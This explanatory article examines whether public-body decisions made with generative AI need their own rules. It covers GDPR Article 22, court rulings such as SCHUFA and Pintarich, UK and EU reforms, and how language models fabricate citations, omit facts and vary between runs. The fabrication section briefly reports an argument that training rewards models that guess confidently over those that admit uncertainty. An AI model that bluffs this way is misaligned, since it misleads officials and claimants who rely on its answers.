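# Should government decisions made with generative AI be governed differently?

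## Which decisions have legal or similarly significant effects?

Public bodies make very large numbers of binding decisions about individuals, such as who receives a benefit, who may build a house and who has to pay a fine. They have used software to help make these decisions for decades, and more recently they have added generative AI, which produces new text or other content. Most of these tools are large language models, which learn from text and write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Officials use them to search policy manuals, summarise case files and draft letters, and in some places a model issues the decision itself. Lawyers and policymakers disagree about whether such uses need separate rules. European data protection law applies its strictest rules on automated decisions only where a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, whatever type of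 software is used.

In an invented case, Ana Novak works part-time in a care home and applies to her city for housing benefit, a payment towards her rent. She sends payslips, her tenancy agreement and three months of bank statements. The statements show a deposit of €6,200, and she encloses a letter from her brother explaining that he lent her the money for their father's funeral. Under the city's rules (also invented), nobody with savings above €5,000 qualifies, although the housing office may disregard savings if a refusal would cause hardship. Two weeks later the city refuses her claim because her savings are too high, and its decision does not mention the letter.

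That refusal is an administrative decision, which is a public body's binding ruling on a particular person or organisation. The city made it in response to Novak's claim. CPAG, a British anti-poverty charity, describes a claim as the way someone asserts an entitlement and asks for a formal decision on it. Novak can amend her claim until the city decides, but afterwards she generally has to challenge the decision or start again.

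The details vary by country, but public law usually attaches the same few conditions to a decision like this one. The city needs a legal basis, so it can refuse Novak only on a ground in the housing rules. It should normally hear her before deciding against her, which here would mean asking about the deposit. It has a duty to give reasons clear enough for her to understand and challenge the decision. She can then appeal to a higher authority, a tribunal or a court. These conditions depend on one another, because her right of appeal is worth little if she never learns that the city counted a loan as savings. The hardship clause also gives the office discretion to choose between lawful outcomes, so two careful officials could read her file and lawfully reach different decisions.

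Automation can make these conditions hard to apply even without a language model. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* (2026), compares how lawyers from different countries would treat two hypothetical applicants. One, modelled on a Dutch case, is a restaurant owner who applies for pandemic aid on an online platform. The last page tells her that she is ineligible, without giving a reason. She cannot correct her entries and gets no hearing before or afterwards. When she asks, the office confirms that the page was a formal denial. Many of the national experts accepted that a page on a screen could be a decision, and Conticelli concludes that a rejection without reasons or a hearing would probably be open to review. The other applicant wants a licence for a newspaper kiosk. In that case an AI program only gives an opinion, but the authority has more discretion because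 it weighs the needs of the area and the applicant's professional standing. The harm the program could do depends on how much its opinion influences the official.

### The test in Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22(1) gives people the right not to face "a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling", where that decision "produces legal effects concerning him or her or similarly significantly affects him or her". Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person. The right therefore applies only if no human took a meaningful part in the decision and the decision has one of these effects. Courts have since ruled on the first condition. There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable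 safeguards. The United Kingdom kept the same test for effects after leaving the EU. Article 22A of its data protection law defines a "significant decision" as one with a legal or similarly significant effect.

The GDPR does not define "legal" or "similarly significant" effects. The usual reference is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), often cited as WP251. The Working Party was the EU's advisory body on data protection. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed the guidelines at its first plenary meeting (EDPB, *Automated decision-making and profiling*). The guidelines do not bind courts.

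In these guidelines, a legal effect is a change to someone's legal rights, legal status or rights under a contract. The Article 29 Working Party gives the freedom to vote and to take legal action as examples of legal rights. Its examples of legal effects include refusal of entry to a country, denial of citizenship, and entitlement to or denial of a benefit granted by law, such as housing benefit. The decision against Novak therefore clearly had a legal effect. A decision in her favour would have had one too, because the test does not depend on whether the outcome is good or bad for the person.

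A similarly significant effect changes no legal right but affects the person about as seriously. According to the guidelines, the decision must have the potential to do at least one of the following:

- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices;
- have a prolonged or permanent impact;
- at the extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination.

The examples include decisions on credit, jobs, access to health services and university admission. The Working Party concedes that it is difficult to be precise about the threshold, and its wording is inconsistent. In one place, an effect need only be important enough to be "worthy of attention", which is a low bar. In another, the threshold must be similar to that of a legal effect. The drafting history supports this stricter reading, because legislators added "similarly" before "significantly affects" when they replaced the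 1995 directive with the GDPR.

The table applies the test to things public bodies do. The benefit, border and university examples come from the guidelines, and the other classifications follow from the definitions.

| What the public body does | Effect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses housing benefit or child benefit | Legal | The law grants the benefit to those who qualify |
| Refuses entry to the country | Legal | The person may not enter |
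| Issues a speeding fine | Legal | The driver now has a duty to pay |
| Rejects a university applicant | At least similarly significant | The rejection can alter a career, even if nobody had a right to a place |
| Flags a benefit claim for inspection | Depends on the case | The flag matters through what it sets off |
| Assigns a place in a queue | Depends on the case | The wait may be trivial or may last years |
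| Forwards a letter to the right department | Normally neither | The person's position stays the same |
| Reminds a tenant that a form is due | Normally neither | The duty existed before the reminder |

The fraud flag is hard to classify because it changes no right by itself, so it is sensible to judge its significance by the consequences that reliably follow from it. If the city stops an existing claimant's payments while it investigates a flag, she loses money to which she may be entitled, and the effect is legal. If a clerk spends ten minutes on the file and clears it, she never notices, and the flag has no legal or similarly significant effect. A home inspection falls between these cases. It intrudes on her private life and may bring weeks of requests for documents, but a single visit has no lasting impact if the inspector finds nothing. The effect becomes significant if the system selects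 her every year, or selects people from one ethnic group far more often than others, because lasting impact and discrimination are both among the Working Party's criteria.

Decisions about a person's place in a queue are similarly hard to classify. Moving a claim from fortieth to forty-fifth should not count as a significant effect if the office clears the whole pile every Friday. On a waiting list for social housing, a lower place can mean several more years in a shelter, and if a statute fixes the order of the list, a wrong place may also deny a legal right. Health services are easier to classify in principle because the guidelines name access to them, but even there a two-day delay for a routine check is much less serious than a six-month delay for surgery.

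In both examples the effect depends on the person as well as the tool. In discussing advertising, the Article 29 Working Party says that processing with little effect on most people may significantly affect minorities or vulnerable adults, such as someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing offers of expensive loans. A public body that classifies a system only once, when it buys it, is therefore likely to miss some of the people the system affects most. The guidelines recommend that organisations unsure whether Article 22 covers their plans carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned.

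Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed rewording it in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new text would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, the presidency of the Council of the EU offered a compromise that keeps the prohibition and clarifies the exception for contracts. Neither the objection nor the compromise concerns the definition of effects. The law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin noted in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, but talks could not begin until the European Parliament had adopted its own.

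### Why the state's position is special

There are good reasons to treat the state separately, even though Article 22 also covers banks and employers, and a refused loan can do more damage than a refused parking permit. A borrower turned down by one bank can try another, but Novak has no other housing office to apply to, so she cannot avoid the city's software. The people most exposed to the state's decisions also tend to have the least to fall back on. The Council of Europe's *Social services and welfare*, part of a handbook on AI and human rights, lists services that include unemployment benefits, support for homeless people and food assistance.

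An administrative decision also generally binds at once. A public body can often act on its own ruling, whereas a company usually has to go to court to collect a bill that a customer disputes. The person affected by the ruling has to challenge it before a deadline, and if nobody does, any mistake in it stands.

Public law already requires much of what people ask of AI regulation. Public bodies must treat people equally and, in most democracies, give reasons for consequential decisions, whether an official, a spreadsheet or a language model produced the result. These duties support the case for separate rules because they make an error by the state more serious than the same error by a shop. But they also weaken that case, since Novak would have grounds for complaint about an ignored letter even without any AI legislation.

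### Three kinds of automation

"AI" is too broad a term for comparing these systems. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 influential papers and found that many either did not specify the system they studied or drew conclusions broader than their evidence. It sorts AI systems into five classes, based on technical differences that affect public values such as accountability. Three broader kinds are enough for administrative decisions.

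A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote in advance. In Novak's case, the rule might be to refuse anyone with savings above €5,000. Benefit platforms in Florida, Texas and California work this way, and Rystrøm and colleagues note that their failures typically came from wrongly coded rules or from policy that was distorted when it was turned into software. Even a rule that is easy to understand can be unfair. Their example is a rule that denies benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

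Scoring systems are statistical models that give a person or case a number or category. They learn from past cases which features tend to go with an outcome. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can inspect how much weight it gives each variable, but even experts cannot follow the logic of more complex models. A scoring system at the housing office might estimate the chance that Novak had understated her savings. It would not take her brother's letter into account unless someone had first turned it into data.

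Generative AI can take a letter as it is and write a paragraph about it. An outside company has usually trained the model for general purposes, and the public body adapts it with instructions in ordinary language. This makes it easy to adopt the model and neglect testing. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on such models to advise business owners, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The answer bound nobody, so it was not an administrative decision, but an employer who followed it would have broken the law. Some newer systems, known as agents, also carry out a series of steps by themselves, such as querying several government databases.

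For a single claim, a score may select the file for checking, a rule may compare the claimant's savings with the limit, and a language model may write the letter.

### Four roles in a case

The same kind of software can contribute a little or a lot to a decision. A language model, for example, can play four roles at the housing office.

A model used for search finds material for the official, such as the section of the policy manual on loans from relatives. If it misses that section, the official may never learn that loans count differently from savings. A model used for summarizing condenses Novak's file to a page. The official still decides, but from the facts the model selected, and a summary that mentions the deposit but omits the letter makes refusal look obvious. A model used for drafting writes the refusal and its reasons for an official to edit and sign. The official then starts from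 a proposed outcome and has to notice what is wrong with a finished text.

Other scholars have classified systems by role, such as whether they suggest a judgement or replace it. Rystrøm and colleagues object that a system that suggests a judgement might return one risk score or several paragraphs of argument, and that these two outputs raise different problems. A useful description of a case therefore states both the kind of system and its role.

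When the model makes the final decision, the city issues the model's output as its ruling, and no official considers the claim first. Novak receives the same refusal as before, with the same legal effect. The decision is also plainly automated, so Article 22 applies. When the model writes a summary or a draft, an official's name is on the letter, and it is less clear whether the official or the model decided.

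## When does an AI draft, summary or score count as the decision?

Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely" on automated processing. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, a token signature doesn't count as human involvement, so a public body can't avoid Article 22 by having an official sign letters without reading them, even though a literal reading would allow it. A case is harder to classify if the official reads and considers a score, a summary or a draft that software produced.

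### The SCHUFA ruling

The leading case concerns consumer credit. SCHUFA, a German company, supplies lenders with scores of how likely a person is to repay a loan. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the lending decisions.

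The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse refused to intervene, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether a score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU held that it can in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling.

The judges began with the word "decision", which the GDPR does not define. According to its preamble, a decision "may include a measure", and the judges read the term as broad enough to cover the result of a calculation. They then found that this decision was based solely on automated processing, because a computer had produced the score by profiling OQ. They applied this condition to the score and not to the lender's refusal, and the rest of the ruling depends on that choice. If they had applied it to the refusal, one bank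 clerk with a real say in the matter might have taken the case outside Article 22.

The remaining condition was the effect on OQ, which depended on how lenders used the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges therefore concluded that the score played a "determining role" and affected OQ at least significantly, so calculating it was already a decision.

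The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. People who face a solely automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would have made no decision and would owe OQ no such information. The bank might owe it but could not supply it, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA arrives at its scores.

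Article 22 prohibits a score that counts as a decision unless an exception applies, so the ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law contained a valid exception.

The judgment is less clear about how heavily a lender must rely on a score for it to count as a decision, and it gives no percentage. The English text uses "draws strongly", while the German version uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively". US federal policy applies a similar threshold, covering AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this score counted as a decision because of a factual finding that refusals were nearly automatic. A score that lenders weigh against income and often disregard would probably stay outside Article 22.

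### The Austrian employment service algorithm

Two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's highest administrative court applied the ruling to a public body. The Public Employment Service (AMS) had developed a statistical model called AMAS, which estimated how likely a job seeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. It used ten kinds of data, including age group, sex, education, health impairments and caring duties, and sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the lowest group could still use 90 to 95% of the service's measures, but not its expensive specialised training. An adviser made the final decision on each person's group.

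Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020, a few months before its use was due to become mandatory. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December, reasoning that the advisers made the decisions and that guidelines and training kept them from adopting the result unquestioned. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). It reasoned that the advisers' final say did not settle the question, because the bank in SCHUFA also had the final say. Guidelines and training might show that advisers did not rely on AMAS alone, but the result could still be decisive. The lower court therefore had to establish which other factors the advisers considered and how much weight they gave them.

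In this judgment, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the SCHUFA test even though AMS both calculated the score and used it. In SCHUFA, the gap that worried the CJEU arose because one company calculated the score and another used it. At least in Austria, then, a public body cannot avoid the test by running the software itself.

The case went back to the Federal Administrative Court, which ruled for AMS again on 1 September 2025. According to PPC Land, the judges found that advisers interviewed every job seeker before assessing them and could, and sometimes had to, depart from the calculated value. The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction. Managers monitored whether advisers were routinely accepting the values, and each regional office had someone who could check a doubtful result. AMAS recorded education on only a three-point scale, so advisers had to assess detailed qualifications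 themselves. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court allowed no ordinary appeal, although the authority could still try an extraordinary one.

The 2025 ruling lists what one court accepted as real human involvement, but most of the items describe how AMS designed the process. AMAS never became mandatory, so the judges could not see how advisers would treat its results across a national caseload. The data protection authority had warned that shorter appointments might lead advisers to adopt its results routinely, and had cited expert reports on people's tendency to follow algorithmic recommendations. The judges answered that they saw no sign of this, given the guidelines and controls.

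AMS won its legal battle too late to use its model. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that AMS had to delete all its AMAS data in autumn 2020, and that its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project. He added that today one would probably use AI instead of the regression calculations used then.

### From scores to summaries and drafts

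A language model that summarises a file or drafts a refusal does not give the official a score, so it is debatable whether SCHUFA applies.

The argument for counting an AI draft or summary as the decision starts from the ruling's reasons, none of which depends on the output being a number. The judges read "decision" broadly, looked at what lenders did in practice and wanted to prevent circumvention of the law. If officials at a housing office sign 98 of every 100 AI-drafted refusals without changing the outcome, the draft appears to determine the result about as firmly as a credit score does. A summary can have the same effect, because an official who reads nothing else cannot weigh a letter that the summary omits.

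In a letter to ministries, courts and other public bodies, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2026) warned that using AI for far-reaching preparation of a decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person makes the final decision. It advised them to document fully how they use AI and how much people actually influence the decision. The letter is guidance that does not bind courts, and it does not define "far-reaching".

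There is also a good case for not treating these outputs, especially summaries, as decisions. A low credit score points towards refusal, and a court can check how often refusal follows, but a neutral summary proposes no outcome, so two officials can read the same one and decide differently. The CJEU also relied on the fact that SCHUFA profiled people, whereas a summary of bank statements may evaluate nothing about the person. Article 22 does cover automated processing other than profiling, but the judgment offers little guidance on it. And if every text that shaped an official's view counted as a decision, a public body might need specific legal authority to use a search engine, and the word "solely" would exclude almost nothing.

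The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises in *What is ADM?* (2026) that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely, in most cases, to have a legal or similarly significant effect. A summary of a benefit claim is harder to classify, because it goes straight to someone who is about to decide that claim.

On balance, SCHUFA applies more easily to drafts than to summaries. A draft refusal contains an outcome, and the city can count how often officials change it. A low count does not prove that officials sign without checking, because they may check 100 drafts and find 98 of them correct. Better evidence would be how many wrong drafts they catch and whether they open the file before signing. For a summary, the useful evidence is whether officials go back to the original documents. The public body holds all of these records, and a claimant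 would usually have to ask a court or regulator to obtain them.

### Pintarich and the missing mental process

OQ wanted the machine's output to count as a decision so that she could find out how the machine worked. In Australia, a taxpayer named Mr Pintarich wanted an automated output to count as a decision because it favoured him. Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required* reports that he owed the Australian Taxation Office A$821,762.75 in tax and had asked it to waive about A$344,000 in interest for late payment. In December 2014 the office sent him a letter accepting a lump sum of A$839,115.43, which according to the letter included the estimated interest.

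He paid in January 2015. The office then told him it was still considering his request, and eventually waived only part of the interest. According to Primerus, an association of law firms, the officer had typed information into a template for bulk letters and had not read the letter before it went out. The officer could not explain how some of the wording had got there.

Pintarich argued that the office had already decided in his favour and could not decide again. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges ruled against him, holding that the letter was not a decision because no mental process of reaching a conclusion lay behind it. Justice Kerr dissented. The judge who first heard the case had taken a view similar to the majority's. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), he found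 no evidence in the letter or the surrounding circumstances that the authorised officer had deliberated. The High Court refused to hear the case that October, according to a Tax Institute article (2018) whose author thought the debate about what counts as a decision was of little practical help to taxpayers.

The CJEU and the Australian Federal Court were answering different legal questions. The CJEU asked whether data protection law protects someone against an automated output, while the Federal Court asked whether an officer had used a statutory power. Even so, a letter that nobody thought about comes under stricter rules in the EU, but has no legal force on the *Pintarich* reasoning. A public body could then disown a favourable letter after someone had relied on it, and someone who received an unfavourable one might have no decision to appeal against.

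Some facts in *Pintarich* support a narrow reading. The officer testified that the office had not yet made a decision, and the template did not let him change the text. An official who edits an AI draft and signs it has done considerably more thinking than that officer did. Some legislatures have also avoided the problem with laws that treat a computer's output as an official's decision.

### The United Kingdom's 2025 Act

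The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. These rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

The Act also reverses the starting point for most decisions. The EU prohibits a solely automated decision with a significant effect unless an exception applies. The UK now generally permits one, as long as the organisation provides four safeguards. It must:

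- inform the person about the decision;
- let her make representations;
- let her obtain human intervention;
- let her contest the decision.

The main remaining restriction concerns sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. An organisation may fully automate a significant decision that rests even partly on such data in only two cases. Either the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the data behind the decision, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. An organisation also may not fully automate a significant decision if its legal ground for using the personal data is the new one called "recognised legitimate interests".

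The restriction on sensitive data is likely to affect language models more than older systems. A rule-based system processes the fields someone has entered, so a housing office can leave out health. A model that reads the whole file will also read the doctor's note a claimant attached to explain why she missed a deadline. If that note influences the result, the office needs to meet the stricter conditions.

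The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* does not define "meaningful" human involvement, but the Secretary of State can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on which practices do or do not count. For the intelligence services, the Act treats a decision as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A clerk who could have opened a file but never did might be enough human involvement under that test, but should not be enough under the general test, which requires her to take part.

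The most detailed explanation so far is the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026. *Automated decision-making*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, gives 29 May as the end of the consultation. The ICO asks organisations to consider together whether a system makes a decision about a person, whether the effect is significant and whether a human is meaningfully involved. An organisation that misidentifies the decision is likely to check for human involvement at the wrong point. In one of the ICO's examples, a hospital system sorts patients by urgency. If staff have no meaningful part in the sorting, the sorting is an automated decision in its own right, even though a doctor will treat every patient later. *New ICO guidance on ADM*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, adds that human involvement must be active and not tokenistic.

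In a report on recruitment, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that many employers described their tools as decision support when there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. A public body can mislabel a tool just as easily.

The British test and SCHUFA will usually lead to the same result, but the British test depends on what the human did, while SCHUFA depends on how far the output determined what followed. If an official spends twenty minutes on every file and still follows the score almost every time, her involvement looks meaningful under the British test, but a court applying SCHUFA could find that the score was decisive.

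### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU has not followed the UK. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal included changes to Article 22, among them a clarification that an automated decision can be permissible even where a human could have made it. Member states resisted these changes. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to their delegations in February, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft of the first compromise had dropped the proposal to weaken the article.

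Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI half of the package on 7 May, while the data protection half fell behind. Article 22 therefore stays as it is until Parliament and the Council agree on a new version. Even then, the clearer exception for contracts in the presidency's April compromise would do little for a housing office, because claimants are entitled to housing benefit by statute, not by contract.

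### The four roles in Novak's case

If the model only searches the policy manual, the official who refuses Ana Novak's claim has made the decision under all of these tests, because the search result doesn't evaluate her or propose an outcome. The official has still made the decision even if the model misses the section on loans from relatives and the official wrongly counts the €6,200 as savings. Novak can appeal against that mistake like any other, but the rules on automated decisions give her no extra protection, even though the software caused it.

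If the model issues the refusal itself, the decision is solely automated and has a legal effect. Novak has no contract with the city and has not consented, so the EU prohibits the decision unless a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The UK would permit it with the four safeguards if it did not rest on sensitive data. Under the reasoning in *Pintarich*, there might be no decision at all, unless a statute treated the output as one. If there was no decision, Novak's claim would still be open, but she would be without the money while she argued this.

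A summary is harder to classify. Suppose the official reads only the model's one-page version of the file, which mentions the deposit but leaves out the brother's letter. She does think about the claim, so the mental process missing in *Pintarich* is present. She has the authority to decide either way, but without the letter she lacks the information to use it well, and a British regulator could reasonably doubt that her involvement was meaningful. Under SCHUFA, the answer depends largely on how much discretion the benefit rule leaves her. The city's savings limit is fixed, so a page that shows the deposit and no loan almost determines the result. The same page would have less effect if the law left more to her judgement. Summaries are therefore most likely to count as decisions where officials have little discretion, which is also where public bodies may see the least risk in using them.

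Whether a draft counts as the decision depends on what the official does before she signs it. If she signs the refusal unread, the decision is solely automated under Article 22 and lacks meaningful human involvement under the British Act, and an Australian court might find that there was no decision. If she opens the file, reads the brother's letter and concludes that the loan still counts as savings, the decision is hers, even if she keeps every word of the draft. An official who reads the draft but not the file, corrects the spelling of Novak's name and signs falls between these cases. A court applying SCHUFA would ask how often the office departs from its drafts, and the ICO would ask whether her part was active or tokenistic. Novak would receive the same letter each time, so she would need the city's records to find out whether anyone had opened her file.

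## How do generative outputs differ from rules and scores?

If a rule-based system refused Ana Novak's claim, an engineer could find the line of code that compared her savings with €5,000, and the same figures would lead to the same refusal tomorrow. A scoring system is harder to interpret, but it normally returns the same number for the same data until someone retrains it. A language model can read her brother's letter directly, but it makes kinds of errors that the other two systems do not.

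### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so a one-page refusal letter takes several hundred steps. During training, the developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it gives high probabilities to the tokens that came next in the training text. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic graders prefer.

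Selecting the next token usually involves chance. Suppose a draft ends with "The deposit counts as" and the model gives "savings" a probability of 60%, "borrowed" 30% and "income" 10%. Software that samples from these probabilities writes "savings" about six times in ten. A setting called temperature changes the odds by raising each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which become about 78%, 20% and 2% after rescaling. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

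No step in this procedure checks whether the sentence is true. Facts affect the output only through training or through documents that someone includes in the prompt, the text the model receives. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps with hard problems, but they also produce that reasoning token by token.

### Fabrication

When a rule is well known, a generative model's most probable wording is usually correct, because the rule appears often in its training text. The model may have seen an obscure rule once or never, but it can still produce a citation with a plausible name, court and year that matches no real case. Training can encourage such guesses. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that a model that always guesses scores higher on developers' tests than one that admits it is unsure.

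The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that used retrieval. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, and one cited a paragraph of the US bankruptcy rules that does not exist. These figures are for products on sale in 2024, so they are not a fair estimate for a tool that an agency buys today.

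Magesh and colleagues' explanation for the failures is still useful. A search for similar wording can return a rule from the wrong place or period. A general rule may also appear so often in a model's training data that the model applies it even when the retrieved text contains an exception. That could hurt Novak, because savings limits are common in benefit systems, while the section on loans from relatives exists only in her city's manual. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test for AI agents that do legal work, lists ignored exceptions and misapplied discretion as separate types of error.

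Results from 2026 vary widely, partly because the tests measure different things. The most favourable come from short factual questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on a test called AA-Omniscience, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives its overall score as 54 on a scale from -100 to +100. If that scale subtracts wrong answers from right ones, as the test's original version did, the model left roughly four questions in ten without a full answer. A housing office should welcome that, because an official can look up whatever the model declines to answer.

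Google's own tests also show rapid improvement. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that hallucination rates fell by more than two thirds with that model. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Argon's successor, Carbon, made about half as many unsupported claims.

Longer and harder tasks produce more errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) started conversations from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and required a citation for each factual claim. The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30% of the time. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked over 8,000 case citations. The share of fabricated citations fell from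 about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The rise may not have continued after OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1, but it shows that a newer model can be worse at a particular task. The study's rates are lower bounds on citation errors, because it did not count real cases cited for claims they do not support.

Demir's experiment comes closer to what happens when an exception is missing from the database. Demir took 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each citing an earlier case, and asked models to pick what that case had decided from a list. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct answer with a similar one from another case, so the right response was "none of these". Six generative models picked a wrong answer in 38% to 86% of those passages. These were cheap models on low reasoning settings, which an office with a large caseload and a small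 budget might well choose.

The same study included models that are closer to scoring systems because they return a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious of these picked a wrong answer in 30% of those passages. It also gave no answer in 26% of the passages where the right answer was available, compared with fewer than 8% for the generative models. An agency therefore has to decide how many unnecessary checks it will accept to avoid one wrong citation.

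A decision must have a legal basis. If generative AI fabricates a rule and the city refuses Novak under it, the refusal has no basis unless another rule supports it. A real rule cited for a point it does not support is harder to notice than an invented one. Demir refers to a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which include this kind of error. Some of the documented cases concern judges' own orders. Software can help find such errors, but Liu and colleagues' best checker, built on GPT-5, caught only 52.8% of the wrong page references they had planted.

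### Omission

A one-page summary of a forty-page file has to leave out most of the file. The model tends to keep what usually matters in similar documents, so it can omit an unusual fact that decides the case. An official who doubts a citation can look it up, but she can't tell from the summary that a letter is missing. To find out, she would have to open the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her.

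Researchers find omission harder to measure than fabrication because they first have to decide which facts a summary should contain. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025), clinicians compared AI-written notes with transcripts of medical consultations. They judged 1.47% of the sentences in the notes to be hallucinated, and found that the notes left out relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The two rates have different bases, but they suggest that a public body that checks only for false statements will miss many errors. British asylum officials encountered both fabrications and omissions when they tried AI summaries.

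*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that points reviewers to possible omissions and unsupported claims in AI summaries of depositions (testimony recorded before a trial). The tool's designers treat such errors as inherent in the technology and leave the final check to a person.

Work on child-welfare files suggests that what generative tools miss may be what professionals need most. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Llama 3.1 to track families' progress in the case notes of a large Canadian agency. The tools could help caseworkers see progress towards agreed goals, but they failed to detect how a case was developing when that required a trained social worker's judgement, which was where staff wanted support.

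Omissions from a summary affect the right to be heard. Novak used that right when she sent her brother's letter, but if the official reads only a summary that leaves the letter out, nobody with authority over the claim has considered her explanation. A rule-based system would ignore the letter too, but its online form would have no field for one, so Novak, her adviser or a court could see from the form what the system did not take into account.

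### Variation between runs and wordings

A model can give different answers to the same question about the same file because sampling involves chance. Setting the temperature to zero should prevent this, but often does not.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A supplier's server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses, and every later token then depends on that choice.

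Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They asked an open model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, then gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as either "Queens, New York" or "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the software to add numbers in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical. A public body that runs its own model could do the same, though the model would run more slowly, but it cannot change a supplier's servers. It may also be unable to control the temperature. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave that setting out.

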